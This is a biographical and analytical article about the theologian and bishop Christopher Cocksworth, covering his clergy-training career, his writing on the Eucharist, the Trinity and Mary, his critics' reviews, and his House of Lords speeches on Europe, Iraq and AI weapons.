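# Christopher Cocksworth: theologian, Bishop of Coventry and member of the House of Lords

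## Who is Christopher Cocksworth, and what did he do before he became a bishop?

Christopher Cocksworth (born 1959) is a Church of England theologian who has been Dean of Windsor, the head of St George's Chapel in Windsor Castle, since November 2023. He ran Ridley Hall, a Cambridge college that trains clergy, from 2001 to 2008, and was Bishop of Coventry from 2008 to 2023. In 2013 he joined the House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the UK Parliament, where he spoke on foreign affairs, education and medical ethics, and argued that people must keep control of weapons that use artificial intelligence.

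### The church and its bishops

The Church of England has 42 dioceses, each a group of parishes under one senior bishop, the diocesan bishop, who ordains its clergy and is responsible for its work. Clergy belong to one of three orders: deacons, priests and bishops. A future priest normally spends a year as a deacon first.

Cocksworth's writing draws on three of the traditions within the Church of England. Evangelicals put the Bible, the cross and personal faith first. Catholic Anglicans, who are not Roman Catholics, stress the historic church, its liturgy and its sacraments. Charismatics stress the present activity and gifts of the Holy Spirit. Many clergy would claim two of these labels or refuse them all. Cocksworth is an "open" evangelical, which means roughly that he keeps evangelical convictions and works readily with other kinds of Anglicans.

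Cocksworth often refers to the Eucharist and the Trinity in his work. The Eucharist, or Holy Communion, is the Christian rite of bread and wine that recalls Jesus's last supper. Anglicans have argued since the Reformation about what happens in it. The Trinity is the teaching that the one God is Father, Son and Holy Spirit.

Church of England bishops hold 26 seats in the House of Lords, where they are known as Lords Spiritual. The Archbishops of Canterbury and York and the Bishops of London, Durham and Winchester get seats as soon as they take office. The other 21 seats are filled by seniority. Under an 1878 rule, described in the explanatory notes to the *Lords Spiritual (Women) Act 2015*, a vacancy goes to the bishop who has led a diocese longest without having a seat. The 2015 Act temporarily changed the rule for these seats so that the most senior eligible woman fills a vacancy ahead of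 any man, and Parliament has since extended the arrangement to May 2030. According to the UK Parliament's notes on the extension, six women entered sooner than the old rule would have allowed. Cocksworth entered by seniority before the 2015 Act.

The bishops have no constituencies. Church in Parliament's *Lords Spiritual*, the Church's own account of their role, says they make "no claims to direct representation" but try to speak for people of all faiths.

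### From Manchester to Salisbury

Cocksworth took a first-class degree in theology at the University of Manchester and then taught in secondary schools. His subjects were Religious Studies and Economics, according to the Diocese of Coventry's biography. He trained for ordination at St John's College, Nottingham, then at the centre of evangelical clergy training. Gordon Kuhrt's 2007 survey, *Evangelical Theological Colleges in the Church of England and Ordinand Numbers 1963-2003*, shows that St John's had more ordinands (people training for ordination) than any other college in both 1983 (90) and 1993 (86).

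Michael Adie, the Bishop of Guildford, ordained Cocksworth deacon in July 1988, and David Wilcox, the Bishop of Dorking, ordained him priest a year later. From 1988 to 1992 Cocksworth held the junior post of curate, in which new clergy learn the job, at Christ Church on Epsom Common in Surrey. While there, he completed a doctorate in 1989 on evangelical thinking about the Eucharist, supervised by Richard Bauckham, a New Testament scholar who later became Senior Scholar at Ridley Hall.

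That was his only parish post. From 1992 to 1997 he was chaplain of Royal Holloway, a college of the University of London. The university later gave him an honorary Doctor of Divinity for his services to education. The better date for the award is 2009, because the Diocese of Coventry announced it that July and the ceremony took place in the Royal Holloway chapel on 15 July. The diocese and St George's House, the conference centre at Windsor Castle, both give 2010 in their biographies of him.

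From 1997 to 2001 he directed the Southern Theological Education and Training Scheme, a regional course based at Sarum College in Salisbury. Students on such courses, unlike those at colleges, keep their homes and often their jobs while they train. The Diocese of Chelmsford's *Ordination Training*, a guide for candidates, says that those who want a paid post may train at a college or on a course, while those who do not will normally spend three years on a course.

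Cocksworth had joined the part of the system that trained ordinands outside the colleges, which was growing. According to Kuhrt's figures, the number of ordinands training this way rose from about 400 in 1993 to about 800 in 2003, while the number in the colleges fell from 673 to 500. In 2001 he moved to a college.

### Ridley Hall

A theological college houses people training for ordination, teaches them theology to degree level and gives them supervised practice in the work of a priest. Ridley Hall opened in 1881 and is named after Nicholas Ridley, a sixteenth-century bishop and martyr. Its founders wanted its teaching to follow the Church of England's Thirty-nine Articles and to stress especially the atonement, justification by faith, the sacraments, the ministry and the Bible. The Church's *Periodic External Review Report* (2019), an official inspection, found that the college still held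 to this evangelical theology, "albeit with a decidedly open and hospitable character".

*A Journey of Faith*, a fundraising brochure from the time of Andrew Norman, Cocksworth's successor as principal, describes how Ridley Hall trains its ordinands. Each belongs to a local church or university chapel throughout the training and spends at least four weeks full time in a parish. Students share lectures, libraries and some worship with the other members of the Cambridge Theological Federation, a partnership that dates from 1972 and includes Methodists, Roman Catholics and Orthodox. Although the college is evangelical, its students therefore meet Christians from other traditions every week.

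When Cocksworth left, the Birmingham Post reported, without giving numbers, that he had led the college "into a period of significant growth". Kuhrt's survey is the best available check, though its counts are ten years apart.

| Year | Ordinands at Ridley Hall | Ordinands at all colleges | Ridley Hall's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 63 | 1,357 | 5% |
| 1973 | 29 | 728 | 4% |
| 1983 | 49 | 735 | 7% |
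| 1993 | 52 | 673 | 8% |
| 2003 | 63 | 500 | 13% |

In the decade to 2003, Ridley Hall rose from seventh largest of 14 colleges to second largest of 11, while the colleges as a whole lost a quarter of their ordinands. But Cocksworth was principal for only the last two years of that decade, and most of the credit must go to Graham Cray, who ran the college from 1992 to 2001. After 2003, the number of ordinands either stopped climbing or rose further and then fell, since the Church of England's inspectors counted 64 in 2018–19.

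There is clearer evidence that the college grew in other ways. Ridley Hall's brochure mentions around 140 students, more than twice the number of ordinands in 2003. About 50 of the students were training as youth workers, on a programme that began in 1998, before Cocksworth arrived. The Simeon Centre for Prayer and the Spiritual Life dates from 2007, during his time there, and taught prayer and spiritual direction inside the college and to churches around the country. By the spring of 2008 the centre was planning its first international conference, with the American writer Eugene Peterson as main speaker, and the college had a new development director, according to Ridley Hall's *News from Ridley* (2008). Kuhrt, writing in 2007, also listed work on theology and the arts, business ethics and leadership among the college's activities, and thought the evangelical colleges in general had shown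 "considerable imagination and energy" in expanding their work.

A national rise in candidates might explain some of this. Christian Today's *Statistics show increased ordinations, vocations and giving* reported that the Church recommended 595 people for ordination training in 2007, against 408 in 1994. But Kuhrt's figures by age show that the number under 40 fell from 252 in 2000 to 209 in 2005. The whole increase between those years came from older people, who were more likely than younger candidates to choose a course over a residential college. A college that held its numbers in the middle of the decade therefore did so without much help from the national trend. "Significant growth" is a fair description of the college's activities, and probably of its student body as a whole, but it is unproven for the number of ordinands under Cocksworth.

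### What a priest is for

In 2002, a year after he came to Ridley Hall, Cocksworth published *Being a Priest Today* with Rosalind Brown, a priest who taught at Sarum College. The book is the closest he came to stating what he thought he was training people to be. It puts what a priest is ahead of what a priest does, and Eden's *Being a Priest Today*, a bookseller's page for the revised edition, describes its subject as "identity and calling rather than function".

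The argument has three stages, which Cocksworth and Brown call the root, the shape and the fruit of priestly life. The root is the Christian understanding of God as being for others and with others. A priest's life, as a human being and as a member of the church, has to grow out of that. The shape covers the priest's tasks, which are leading worship, handling the word of God, and prayer sustained by love, faith and hope. The fruit is the character such a life should produce. Eden's *On Being a Priest Today*, which describes another edition, lists holiness, reconciliation and blessing. The description of the first edition on AbeBooks has a different third part, a modern version of the old monastic vows: living faithfully, living honestly and living simply.

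If a priest's duties depend on the kind of person who carries them out, then shared prayer, shared meals and a few years of being observed by tutors look less like extras in a college's training. A list of skills and some evening classes might be enough if a priest were simply someone who performs certain duties. This doctrine is convenient for the head of a residential college, but it would be unfair to read the book as a defence of Ridley Hall, because Cocksworth had spent the previous four years running a non-residential course and Brown was still teaching in Salisbury.

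A more serious worry comes from his own evangelical tradition. Evangelicals have usually insisted that all Christians share in the priesthood, and some dislike calling clergy "priests" at all. To them, talk of a special priestly identity can sound like creating a separate caste. Starting from God's being for others partly answers this worry, because it defines priests by the people they serve. The new ordination services, which Cocksworth was helping to revise in the same period, take a similar approach.

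The book sold steadily. A revised edition followed in 2006 to take account of those services, and according to Eden's page, it was entering a fourth printing. The publisher's promotional text there also describes it as the first book people recommend to anyone considering ordination, which is not implausible.

### Writing the Church's prayers

Cocksworth was a member of the Liturgical Commission, which drafts services for the Church of England at the request of the House of Bishops. According to the Church, the commission also advises on experimental services, exchanges ideas with other churches and promotes the understanding of worship. Some accounts give 1999 as the year he joined, but a 2008 Birmingham Post report and the Diocese of Coventry's biography both give his years of service as 1996 to 2006. Those dates would make him a member throughout the development of *Common Worship*, the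 family of modern services that the Church began to introduce in 2000.

He worked on *Daily Prayer*, its book of morning, evening and night services for every day of the year, and on its services at which bishops ordain deacons, priests and new bishops. He also wrote a short guide to *Daily Prayer*, published in 2001 by Grove Books, which produces booklets for clergy.

Ordination services are important, though rarely used, because in them the Church of England states publicly what it thinks clergy are. According to the Church's study edition, the Commission and the committee that revised its work "had Bibles constantly open in front of them" and built new sentences from biblical phrases. A line about "Christ's own flock, bought by the shedding of his blood" draws mainly on the Book of Acts, with echoes of two other books. The drafters also kept a good deal from the services of 1662 and 1980.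 The General Synod, the Church's governing assembly, then had to approve the result and, in doing so, declare that it did not depart from the Church's doctrine in any essential matter.

The service for deacons begins with the whole people of God, whom God forms into "a royal priesthood" and baptism summons to witness to God's love. Only then does the bishop say that God has given various ministries to serve them. This answers the evangelical worry about caste, because the clergy exist for the sake of a priesthood that all Christians already share. Later the bishop tells the new deacons to remember that the people they will serve "are made in God's image and likeness", a doctrine Cocksworth would rely on heavily when he spoke about machines. A committee wrote these texts, so nobody can assign a particular sentence to him, but they show the kind of thinking that surrounded his own.

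In March 2008 the Queen approved his nomination to succeed Colin Bennetts as Bishop of Coventry. He was 49, and the Birmingham Post noted that he would be the youngest diocesan bishop in the Church of England.

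## What does he argue about the Eucharist, the Trinity and the Spirit?

In his first book, *Evangelical Eucharistic Thought in the Church of England* (1993), a revision of his doctoral thesis, Cocksworth argued that evangelicals had their own eucharistic tradition, which they had neglected and should revive. Much of his later theology builds on that argument.

### Evangelicals at communion

Cocksworth argues that evangelicals valued the Eucharist most highly when their movement was strongest. He traces the subject from the sixteenth-century Reformers, through the Puritans and the eighteenth-century revival, to the end of the nineteenth century. He later listed his main examples in *Holding Together*, a 2004 lecture in Durham that was published the next year in the theological journal *Anvil*. They include Thomas Cranmer, the archbishop behind the first English prayer books; the Puritan John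 Owen; the Wesley brothers; and Charles Simeon. Thomas Haweis, another leader of the revival, wrote that people who avoided the Lord's Supper "confirm that they have no friendship for Christ".

The middle of the book deals with the twentieth century, when the Church of England began to replace its old services. Evangelicals feared the change in the 1950s because they saw the Book of Common Prayer as the living memorial of Cranmer's doctrine. By the time the Alternative Service Book appeared in 1980, they welcomed new services, and Cocksworth gives much of the credit to the evangelical liturgist Colin Buchanan.

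This kind of evidence shows more about leaders than about congregations. Simeon's love of communion is little evidence of how often his congregation received it, and a movement can be both strong and devout without one causing the other. Still, if the heroes of the evangelical past cared this much about the Eucharist, a modern evangelical who cares about it is not borrowing from Catholics.

### Sacrament, presence and sacrifice

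In the last part of the book, Cocksworth says what evangelicals should now believe. He first asks what bread and wine can add if, as evangelicals hold, people receive Christ by hearing the gospel and believing it. He answers that communion has a "unique functional force", and therefore a "level of ontological intensity" that the church's other activities do not ordinarily have, although it does not give access to a reality found nowhere else. He seems to mean that Christ is also present in preaching, but more intensely in communion.

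Cocksworth distinguishes "affective" from "effective" accounts of Christ's presence in the Eucharist. On an affective account, the bread and wine remind believers of the cross and so strengthen their faith. On an effective account, God uses them to give believers union with Christ. Cocksworth finds the affective account in Cranmer, for whom "the bread helps a job to be done". He finds the effective account in the Elizabethan theologian Richard Hooker, who thought that under certain conditions God does the job through the bread and wine themselves. Cocksworth sides with Hooker. He writes that the elements do more than help people meditate on the cross, because "they actually mediate that reality".

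Sacrifice is the hardest subject for an evangelical. Cranmer and the other Reformers rejected the teaching that a priest at the altar offers a sacrifice for sin, because Christ's death on the cross was the only such offering. Cocksworth cautiously readmits the word for two things that worshippers do, neither of which adds anything to Christ's sacrifice. They acknowledge that Christ died for them, which he calls a sacrifice of identification or proclamation. They also give up their claim to an independent life and ask to share more fully in Christ's, which he calls a sacrifice of participation.

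### Sagovsky's objections

Nicholas Sagovsky, then Dean of Clare College, Cambridge, reviewed the book for Anvil in 1993. He shared its aim and admired its boldness, but thought its theology went wrong in several places.

Sagovsky's first criticism was that Cocksworth had misread Cranmer by conceding far too much to Gregory Dix, an Anglican monk who claimed that Cranmer's bread had nothing to do with Christ's body. Buchanan, by contrast, had argued that for Cranmer God really gives grace at the moment of eating and drinking. The historian Peter Newman Brooks had described a "two-level eating", in which the mouth takes bread while the soul feeds by faith on Christ in heaven. The mistake damaged Cocksworth's own case, because Cranmer, as the author of the Prayer Book, would be an excellent ally for an evangelical who wants to say that God acts through communion.

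Cranmer's writings give both Sagovsky and Cocksworth some support. According to *The Lord's Supper in England* (2015), an article comparing Cranmer with modern evangelicals, the mature Cranmer taught that Christ is present in those who worthily eat and drink, though not in the bread and wine. This makes communion far more than a visual aid, but he also taught that believers feed on Christ continually, not only at communion. The article cites the scholar Jeanes, who finds the idea of bread and wine as instruments of grace in Cranmer's 1548 service and contrasts it with Cranmer's later theology. Sagovsky is right that Cranmer expected a real meeting with Christ at communion. It is much less clear that Cranmer thought the bread and wine bring about that meeting, so Cocksworth's reading is defensible on that point.

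Sagovsky's next and more fundamental objection was to Cocksworth's claim that there is "a very real difference" between a Christian's involvement in Christ's death and involvement in his risen and ascended life. For Cocksworth, Christians are identified with Christ's death, in that they accept by baptism and faith that he died in their place, but they participate in his life. Sagovsky replied that Paul makes no such distinction. Paul writes in Romans 6 of people baptised into Christ's death, and in Galatians 2 of being crucified with Christ. Cocksworth barely discussed such texts, and did not discuss 1 Corinthians 10:16, where Paul calls the cup and the bread a sharing in Christ's blood and body. Sagovsky could not find the distinction in Karl Barth, the Swiss theologian Cocksworth drew on for it, and thought it spoiled Cocksworth's reading of Hooker too.

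Evangelicals want some such line because worshippers who take part in Christ's death may seem to be adding to an offering that he completed once and for all. Sagovsky understood this fear but argued that unless Christians can in some sense say "we offer", the language of sacrifice is dead. He thought Cocksworth's thinner version would satisfy almost no traditional Catholic, and suggested instead that Christ offers his people to the Father and to the world. He was also astonished that the book did not discuss propitiation, the turning away of God's anger at sin, which many evangelicals consider central to the cross. The chapter on sacrifice could therefore leave both Catholics and conservative evangelicals feeling that it had passed over their main concern.

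The remaining objection concerns religious experience, which Cocksworth proposed to judge by how far it fits the apostles' own experience of the gospel. Sagovsky doubted that anyone can compare two experiences, as opposed to two descriptions of them. He also saw a pastoral danger. If the rite's special reality depends on its special force, Christ would seem to be less present to a believer who feels nothing at communion than to an enthusiast in the next pew. The basic reason for holding a communion service is that Jesus commanded it. Evangelicals, Sagovsky said, have usually believed from Scripture that God acts in the Eucharist and drawn their feelings from that belief, while Cocksworth argued from experience to belief.

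This objection works well against the test Cocksworth proposed, but less well against his doctrine of presence, because "functional force" need not mean a force that anyone feels. If God gives union with Christ through bread and wine, he can give it to a bored communicant. Cocksworth also put more weight on Scripture and obedience in his later work. In the Durham lecture he called the Eucharist the "most scripturally attested action of Christian worship" and cited Christ's command before discussing what evangelicals say they have experienced. In *Worshipping the God of the Gospel* (2008), an address at Ridley Hall, he told evangelicals that they disobey Jesus if they neglect baptism and the Lord's Supper.

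Other reviewers were kinder. World of Books, a bookseller, quotes the Anglican Theological Review, whose reviewer called the book "thorough, scholarly and often brilliant", and Christopher Hill in The Tablet, who thought its lessons for relations between churches important. Booksellers select favourable extracts, so these show only that the book had serious admirers. James Empereur's notice in the Journal of Ecumenical Studies is the most useful, because he praised the constructive theology as well as the history and found in it "a solid outline" for present-day evangelicals, though Sagovsky doubted that evangelicals would accept it.

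### To the Father, through Christ, in the Spirit

In 1997 Cocksworth published two works on the Trinity. *Holy, Holy, Holy* introduces the doctrine through worship, and its publisher says it is about how people meet God when they pray "through Jesus and in the Spirit". *The Trinity Today*, an article in the journal Studia Liturgica, is about the opportunities and challenges the doctrine presents for the study of liturgy. He explained the pattern of prayer more fully in the Durham lecture.

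He said there that Christ's whole life was an act of worship offered to the Father, which reached its height on the cross. Christ was both the priest and the sacrifice. Other human beings cannot worship God adequately by their own efforts, but they can share in what Christ has done because the Spirit unites them with him and with his people. Christians therefore offer themselves to the Father, through Christ, in the Spirit. On this view, the Trinity describes what happens in church, and even a congregation with no interest in doctrine depends on it to worship.

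He used four Greek terms to describe how such worship works, and an ordinary communion service shows what they mean.

The service opens with Bible readings and a sermon, which are a form of catechesis, or teaching. People cannot remember events they have never heard about, and Cocksworth warned that without careful teaching their memories will "wander into fantasy and then apostasy". He said he had grown tired of evangelical services with a single passage, badly read, and a sermon that used it to introduce a talk on something else.

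At the Eucharist the minister retells the story of the Last Supper and the congregation recalls Christ's death and resurrection. This remembering, called anamnesis, has long been disputed. Some Catholics have held that the ritual makes the past event present. Cocksworth thought evangelicals were right to be suspicious of this, because the crucifixion happened only once. But he agreed with Catholics that Christian remembering is something the church does together, and that it must connect people with the past. Since nobody now alive was at the crucifixion, he thought worshippers needed the Spirit, whom Charles Wesley called the "Remembrancer Divine", to let them share in a memory that the church has carried since the event itself.

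The minister also prays for the Spirit to act, which is called epiclesis, or invocation. Cocksworth wanted the word to cover not only a sentence in the prayer over the bread and wine but also an admission, throughout the service, that people cannot approach God by their own power or goodness.

When the people then eat and drink, the service becomes prolepsis, an anticipation of the kingdom of God, in which God will have reconciled humanity and renewed creation. Cocksworth called this only a taste of the kingdom, since worship in the present age always includes grief for what has not yet come.

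Cocksworth argued that the Spirit works through physical things, such as bread, voices and hands. Evangelicals worry that this gives the clergy control over God's grace, and he agreed that it can, when "the servants of God's gift become managers of God's favour". But he did not think this risk was a reason to deny that God uses physical means, since preaching is one of them.

In the lecture, Cocksworth also tried to settle a long dispute between evangelicals and Catholics over whether the Eucharist is mainly concerned with the body of Christ that died on the cross or with his risen and glorified body. He called this "an unnecessary divide". He argued that the Spirit uses the biblical story to take worshippers to Christ's death, and then on to the living Christ, with whom their fellowship deepens. The crucified Christ and the risen Christ are the same person, and communicants meet him through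 his death.

This answers that particular dispute well but doesn't resolve others. It neither confirms nor refutes the Catholic belief that the bread becomes Christ's body. Some Catholics also believe that the rite makes the cross present, but Cocksworth rules this out before he begins the reconciliation.

Cocksworth's lecture partly answers Sagovsky's complaint that he had separated Christ's death from his risen life, though he did not write it as a reply. The Spirit now connects worshippers with both in a single movement, and they offer themselves to the Father through Christ's own offering, which is close to the "we offer" that Sagovsky wanted. But Cocksworth's wording keeps some of the old imbalance when he says that Christians "remember his death and receive his life". Sagovsky claimed that they share in the death in just the same way as they share in the life, and remembering a death,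 even with the Spirit's help, is less than dying with Christ.

### Gospel, church and Spirit

The lecture's wider aim was a Catholic form of evangelicalism "in the Spirit", which Cocksworth said he had pursued since he was about twenty. He thought the phrase "Catholic evangelical" was closer to a repetition than to a contradiction, as many people would call it. "Evangelical" comes from the Greek for gospel, and "catholic" from the Greek for "according to the whole". The gospel brings people into the church, and the church exists to pass on the gospel. Anyone fully committed to one is therefore committed to the other, and neither is possible without the Spirit.

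He developed the idea in *Holding Together: Gospel, Church and Spirit*, published in 2008, the year he became a bishop. In his Ridley Hall address that September, at a conference organised by the Liturgical Commission, he summarised it by saying that the great virtue of evangelicals is the gospel, that of Catholics is the church and that of charismatics is the Spirit. He thought Anglican evangelicalism "ideally, perhaps uniquely, poised" to bring the three together, because it belongs to an ancient church, was shaped by the Reformation and is open to charismatic worship.

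Cocksworth wanted evangelicals to treat the official liturgy as "a framework for freedom", with prophecy and prayer for healing inside it. He asked songwriters for new settings of ancient texts and for songs about baptism and communion. In Durham he had complained that too many parishes offered a choice between lifeless liturgy and no liturgy. He also did not want to blend everything together, which he feared would produce "a flat liturgical fenland of no interest to anyone".

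Edward Dowler, then vice-principal of St Stephen's House, an Anglo-Catholic college in Oxford, reviewed the book in the Church Times that October. He called it "scholarly and inspiring" and noted that Cocksworth wanted each tradition to change. Catholics, for example, should tone down the French theologian Henri de Lubac's claim that whatever is true of Christ is also true of the church, and some evangelicals and charismatics should stop assuming that set prayers stifle freedom.

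Dowler also noticed that Cocksworth left out the liberals. Anglicans have often named Scripture, tradition and reason as their authorities, whereas Cocksworth names gospel, church and Spirit. Dowler inferred that Cocksworth did not accept reason as an authority in its own right and saw little of use in the Church of England's liberals. Dowler did not pursue this point, but it matters more than any he did pursue. Liberals are a large part of the Church of England and are involved in most of its disputes, so a plan to reconcile the other three groups might replace several small divisions with one large one.

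Dowler's stated criticisms, which he called quibbles, were about tone and style. He thought Cocksworth was too anxious to reassure evangelicals, telling them that Thomas Aquinas is "full of the gospel" and that the Wesleys' teaching on the Eucharist can "sail very close to the wind". Fifteen years earlier Sagovsky had found Cocksworth "remarkably cavalier" about evangelical concerns, so either he had become more cautious or he was writing for more nervous readers. Dowler also disliked the bullet points and the alliteration, and pointed to a long run of words beginning with p in one passage on the Wesleys. The lecture is similarly patterned, with its sentences in matching sets.

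### Mary

*Mary, Bearer of Life* (2023) applies the same method to Mary, a subject that evangelicals have mostly left to others. Martin Warner, the Bishop of Chichester, explained in his review that Cocksworth was responding to Mary's apparent absence from the tradition that formed him. The book's five parts are called Chosen, Called, Redeemed, Fulfilled and Loved. Cocksworth starts from the New Testament passages about her and reads them with help from Eastern Christian poets, including Ephrem the Syrian and the tenth-century Armenian monk Gregory of Narek. He also uses modern Roman Catholic teaching and the agreed statements of Anglican and Roman Catholic theologians.

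Four of the parts end with a case study in ethics. The Living Church, an Anglican magazine, lists the subjects, in order, as abortion, education, nuclear weapons and the environment. Warner's review also mentions child welfare, which is probably part of the study on education. He says that bishops often comment on these matters, except for abortion, on which they are usually silent. He thought the treatment of abortion "exemplary in its reticent sensitivity and honesty", and the magazine's reviewer called the ethical discussions "open-handed". These comments suggest that Cocksworth wanted to help readers think more than he wanted to issue rulings.

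Warner's review is warm. His only real complaint is that he wanted more, especially about Mary in art, and he connected this with an Anglican reluctance to define too much. Roman Catholics have a formal dogma about Mary's life in heaven, but Cocksworth turns to the Victorian poet and priest John Keble, who wrote that we do not yet see her crown. Warner, a Catholic Anglican, thought this left room for belief to grow, though a Roman Catholic reader could fairly call it an evasion.

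Dowler also reviewed this book, and thought it deserved to become "an Anglican classic". Janet Quarry's praise in the Baptist Times is more surprising than praise from Catholic Anglicans for a book about Mary. She is a lifelong Baptist with "an inbuilt distrust of too much focus on Mary", and she had heard Cocksworth preach once or twice and found him incomprehensible, but she thought the book was a delight.

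## What has he done in public office since 2008?

As Bishop of Coventry, Cocksworth led a diocese of about 200 parishes and inherited a tradition of peace work that began with the bombing of the city's cathedral in 1940. He drew on this tradition in most of his main speeches in the House of Lords and in his work on the Church of England's dispute about sexuality.

### Coventry and Dresden

In November 1940 German bombers killed 568 people in Coventry, by Coventry Cathedral's count, and reduced the medieval cathedral to a shell. Richard Howard, its senior priest, wrote "Father, forgive" in the ruins. In a BBC broadcast from the ruins on Christmas Day, he said his people were trying to put aside all thoughts of revenge and that Britain would have to make friends of its enemies after the war. The cathedral later built links with German cities, and its international network, the Community of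 the Cross of Nails, works for reconciliation in places of conflict. Coventry and Dresden have been twin cities since 1959, according to the Dresden Trust's *German State Visit to Coventry Cathedral*.

Cocksworth discussed Howard's words in *Faiths in conflict and harmony in the 21st century* (2013), a lecture he gave at Stansted Park, a country house in Sussex. He thought Howard left "them" out of Jesus's words on the cross, "Father, forgive them", because Christians regard everyone as complicit in the world's suffering, even the victims of an air raid. He did not mean that everyone is equally guilty. He said that justice demanded the full condemnation of the Nazis, and compassion required help for ordinary Germans whose homes the Allies had destroyed.

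His own part in this work was largely visits, sermons and friendships. Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Coventry, the Rt Revd Dr Christopher Cocksworth* lists him as a trustee of the Dresden Trust and, by virtue of his office, of the foundation for the Frauenkirche, the Dresden church destroyed in the bombing of 1945 and since rebuilt. He gave a blessing there on an anniversary of the raid. In his *2022 Tribute to HM Queen Elizabeth II*, Cocksworth recalled her 1992 visit to Dresden as a brave act that exposed emotions still raw in the city but helped to heal it.

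On 1 October 2021 the German ambassador, Andreas Michaelis, presented him with the Commander's Cross of the Order of Merit, one of Germany's highest honours. The Diocese of Coventry's *Bishop Christopher honoured by Germany's Federal President* quotes Michaelis's praise for Cocksworth's dedication to Coventry's links with Kiel and Dresden. Cocksworth accepted the award with thanks for what the people of Coventry had done. He had reason to credit others, since the twinning with Dresden was almost fifty years old when he arrived. His contribution was attention to a friendship that his predecessors had made, at a time when Brexit was straining it.

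### Religious identity and peace

Cocksworth's main question in the Stansted Park lecture was whether people can hold firmly to one religion and live at peace with those who hold another. He wanted them to go further into their own scriptures and reread them in the light of God's compassion, whereas a common answer is that they should hold their religion less firmly.

He began with Lewis Way, the nineteenth-century evangelical who had owned the house. Way read in Paul's letter to the Romans that "all Israel will be saved" and concluded that Christians owed Jews kindness and civil rights. He also wanted to convert them and return them to the land of Israel, because he thought Christ's second coming depended on it. In the 1960s the Roman Catholic Church's Second Vatican Council used the same chapters of Romans to call for respect and dialogue, arguing that God does not take back his gifts or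 his call. Cocksworth admired how both had returned to the Bible and found a new sense of responsibility for Jews. He did not say whether Christians should still try to convert them.

His reading of the Good Samaritan is more original. Jews and Samaritans had been enemies for centuries, and each side remembered recent atrocities by the other. Cocksworth connected the parable with a passage in 2 Chronicles in which people from Samaria clothe and feed Jewish prisoners of war and take them home to Jericho. On this reading, Jesus reminded his hearers of a kindness recorded in their own Bible, without telling them that all religions are equally true. Cocksworth pointed out that Jesus was willing to tell Samaritans they were wrong.

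Cocksworth began his work with Coventry's faith leaders by inviting them to meals at his house. He found that the meals led to talk about holiness, then to friendship and shared causes, and only later to theology. He also recommended Scriptural Reasoning, in which Jews, Christians and Muslims read passages from one another's scriptures together. Participants try to understand each other well enough to go on disagreeing peacefully, rather than to reach agreement.

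This is good advice for people who already want peace, but it is harder to see how it would reach those who don't. Cocksworth took from Augustine the rule that any interpretation of the Bible that goes against love is false, and quoted the Muslim scholar Aref Ali Nayed on a similar rule about the Qur'an. A militant could accept either rule and say that his violence protects people he loves. Cocksworth's best evidence came from Coventry. After the murder of the soldier Lee Rigby in London in 2013, when some people threatened reprisals against Muslims, the city's police, council and other faith groups stood with its Muslims. He thought Coventry's story had inspired them, though other cities without such a story may have done the same.

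### Entering the House of Lords

Cocksworth became a member of the House of Lords on 19 November 2012 and took his seat at a ceremony of introduction on 15 January 2013. UK Parliament's *The Lord Bishop of Coventry* gives the first date for his arrival, and *The Bishop of Coventry*, on the independent site TheyWorkForYou, gives the second. The Diocese of Coventry's *The role of Bishops in the House of Lords* gives January 2012, which is probably a slip for 2013.

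He made his maiden speech on 7 March 2013, in a debate for International Women's Day. The General Synod had narrowly rejected women bishops the previous November, and Cocksworth told the House that the existing bishops were "impatient" for women to join them. He said women made up 30 per cent of the priests in his diocese. The full text, in Parallel Parliament's *International Women's Day Debate* (2013), also reports that Coventry's churches had fed 18,000 people since their food bank opened in 2011, and that almost one in four of the city's children were reportedly living in poverty. He said men had mostly waged war, while women and children had suffered from it. His own grandmother died in 1917 while running from a Zeppelin raid. He asked that people marking the coming centenary of the First World War remember the grief of German widows and mothers as well as that of British ones.

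He was the bishops' lead speaker on foreign affairs in the House of Lords. For about two weeks a year he was also "duty bishop", leading the prayers that open each day's sitting and taking part in whatever business followed. In 2023 he sat on the committee that examined the use of AI in weapon systems.

### Europe

Cocksworth spoke about the European Union both before and after the 2016 referendum. In a November 2014 speech (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Coventry takes part in debate on the UK's membership*, 2014), he said he was not qualified to add up the costs and benefits of membership. He wanted the argument to be about "something higher than money", and above all about peace. He said Britons should ask what they could do through Europe as well as what Europe could do for them.

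Cocksworth also criticised the EU, calling its democratic deficit a matter of profound concern, and wanted a new balance between national and European power. Drawing on theology, he said the EU had learned much from the Roman Catholic idea of subsidiarity, which in politics means that decisions belong at the lowest level able to make them. He thought this idea implied a single organic whole. Anglican, Protestant and Orthodox churches have a different model, in which independent bodies bind themselves to one another by promises, and he suggested that Europe might need some elements of this model too.

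In October 2019 Cocksworth asked the government how it would repair friendships between cities, schools and other organisations, and whether it would make it easy for people, especially the young, to keep visiting each other. The chairman of the German board of the Community of the Cross of Nails had told him that he felt personally rejected by Britain. Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Coventry says we need to repair damage to relationships* (2019) records that the minister, Lord Callanan, agreed that relationships needed nurturing.

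In the same speech Cocksworth said that people who wanted to leave, too, cared about more than money, because they were prepared to pay an economic price. This was generous, and it exposed a weakness in what he had said five years earlier, when he hoped that a debate about ideals would "put the soul back into Europe". Self-government is also an ideal, and many voters who put it above money chose to leave.

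### Moral debt, Iraq and the arms trade

In May 2015, when the new government was promising to reduce the national debt, Cocksworth told the Lords that Britain also had a moral debt to other countries. He cited its permanent seat on the UN Security Council, its long history of influence abroad, and the mixed legacy European powers had left in many places then at war. He said Britain could meet this debt by defending freedom of religion, which by his figures was restricted for three-quarters of the world's population, and by helping countries reconcile after conflict. He asked whether religious freedom would be a specific priority in the Foreign Office's business plan. According to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Coventry speaks on religious freedom and conflict resolution* (2015), he singled out Iraq, where he said the future looked bleak without a plan for reconciliation once Islamic State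 had fallen.

He returned to the subject of Iraq in January 2018, after visiting the country and meeting its president and prime minister. On the previous Christmas Eve, 2,000 people had attended the first Mass in Mosul for three and a half years, but within hours the city again had almost no Christians, because it was still unsafe for them to stay. Cocksworth argued that military victory was only the first stage of defeating Islamic State, and that Britain had a moral duty to help rebuild a country in whose wars it had taken part, as well as a strategic interest in doing so. He said the safety of Christians, Yazidis and other minorities would be a measure of whether Iraq had dealt with the causes of extremism.

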